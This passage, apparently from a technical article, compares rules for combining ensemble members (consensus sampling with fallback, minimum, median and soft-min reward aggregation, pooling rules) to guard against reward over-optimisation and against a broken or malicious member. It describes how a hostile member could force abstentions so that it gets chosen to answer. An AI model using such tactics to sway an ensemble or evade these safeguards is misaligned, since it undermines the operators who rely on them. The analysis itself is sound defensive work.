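*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) proposes a version that always answers. It records rejected outputs and, after R failures, falls back to choosing one of them using the probabilities the members gave them. Its risk bound is the original bound plus the chance of reaching the fallback times the risk of the fallback answer. The second term becomes small as R grows if the members overlap well, but with little overlap it may stay large for any practical R.

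In simulations, the new version returned far more answers from safe models. However, the comparison counted every abstention as a failure, and the new version also returned roughly twice as many answers from unsafe models. With one sound member and the outlier, the method's assumption of a safe majority does not hold, and the fallback would nearly always return C.

### Minimum and median reward scores

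For reward models, the pointwise minimum and median correspond to taking the lowest and the median score. KL-penalised training turns a score r into a factor of exp(r/β), so the lowest score gives the smallest of the members' factors and the median score gives the middle one.

Coste and colleagues argue that taking the minimum prevents over-optimisation as long as at least one member does not overestimate the true reward. This argument covers overestimates but not underestimates. Suppose four of five reward models score a good answer 5 and a bad answer 0, while the fifth scores the good answer −10 and the bad one 5. The minimum is −10 for the good answer and 0 for the bad one, so training would favour the bad answer. The mean scores are 2 and 1, and the medians are 5 and 0, so using either would favour the good answer.

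Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive a family of rules that runs from the mean to the minimum:

combined score = −b × log( average of exp(−r_i/b) )

This is the lowest total an adversary could reach by reweighting the members, where the total is the weighted average score plus a penalty of b times the KL divergence of the weights from equal ones. When b is very large, the penalty keeps the weights nearly equal, so the result is close to the mean score. As b approaches zero, the adversary can put all the weight on the lowest score, and the result approaches the minimum.

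Rules in this family protect against inflated scores by making each member's veto stronger. When b equals the training penalty β, for example, the factor for each output is the harmonic mean of the members' factors exp(r_i/β), whereas averaging the scores gives their geometric mean. If four of five members agree on an output and the fifth overrates it, the harmonic mean can rise by at most 25%, however large the error. But if the fifth member underrates the output by 2 points and β is 0.1, the output's odds fall by a factor of about 97 million under the harmonic mean, compared with about 55 when the scores are averaged.

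When uncertainty about a score is normally distributed, the formula reduces to the mean minus the variance divided by 2b. This is the variance penalty that Coste and colleagues tested, with λ = 1/(2b). Hahami and colleagues recommend it as a default for small ensembles, although the variance is hard to estimate from so few scores. With five members, the estimate's typical relative error is about 71%.

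The median ignores extreme scores in both directions. Dietrich and List describe it, for an odd number of members, as the only value that one majority considers not too high and another majority not too low. It still fails when most members share an error, as seems to have happened in the experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues.

Both rules need the members' scores to share a zero point. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) uses the minimum in a method that trains policies directly on preferences, without separate reward models. It treats each policy's log probability ratio to the reference model as a score. Before taking the minimum, it adjusts each score using preference data that its policy did not train on, which gives the scores a common zero point.

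### What each rule costs

A rule that ignores a lone dissenter will do so even when the dissenter is right. The table gives each rule's forecast in the three-outcome example, followed by its log loss if A happens and if C happens.

| Rule | A | B | C | Loss if A | Loss if C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic pool | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.818 | 1.75 | 0.20 |
| Linear pool | 0.653 | 0.007 | 0.340 | 0.43 | 1.08 |
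| Logarithmic pool, floor of 0.01 | 0.790 | 0.037 | 0.173 | 0.24 | 1.76 |
| Smallest maximum KL divergence | 0.243 | 0.010 | 0.747 | 1.42 | 0.29 |
| Rescaled minimum | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.9998 | 9.21 | 0.0002 |
| Pointwise median | 0.980 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.02 | 4.61 |
| Consensus sampling, when it answers | 0.970 | 0.010 | 0.020 | 0.03 | 3.92 |

Leaving B aside, the median has a lower average loss than the logarithmic pool if the outlier is right less than about 28% of the time when the panel splits like this. The outlier could easily be right more often than that on a panel of calibrated specialists who each have private evidence, but probably not on a panel where one member may be broken or hostile.

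Kalai and colleagues accept losing some brilliant answers because the only member to give such an answer could also be the malicious one. They give the example of Dual_EC_DRBG, a random-number generator that seemed the best-designed option when the US standards agency NIST adopted it but turned out to contain a deliberate backdoor.

Most of these rules are also no longer externally Bayesian, so the result can depend on whether shared evidence arrives before or after pooling. Suppose three members give A, B and C the probabilities (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), (0.2, 0.7, 0.1) and (0.4, 0.1, 0.5), and everyone then learns that C is impossible. Taking the pointwise median and then removing C gives A a probability of 0.57, while removing C first gives 0.67. A developer who removes forbidden words from a set of language models would face the same ambiguity. The earlier rule that takes medians of log-probability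 ratios avoids this ambiguity and gives C only 0.01 in the earlier three-outcome example, but it treats the outcomes unequally.

Abstention has a drawback too, because the unanswered question still has to be dealt with. If the system passes it to a randomly chosen member, a hostile member can cause abstentions by giving low probability to the sound members' answers, and will then sometimes be chosen to answer. Passing the question to a person avoids that problem, but a person can handle only a limited number of questions. The operator therefore has to decide how many abstentions are acceptable before choosing R.
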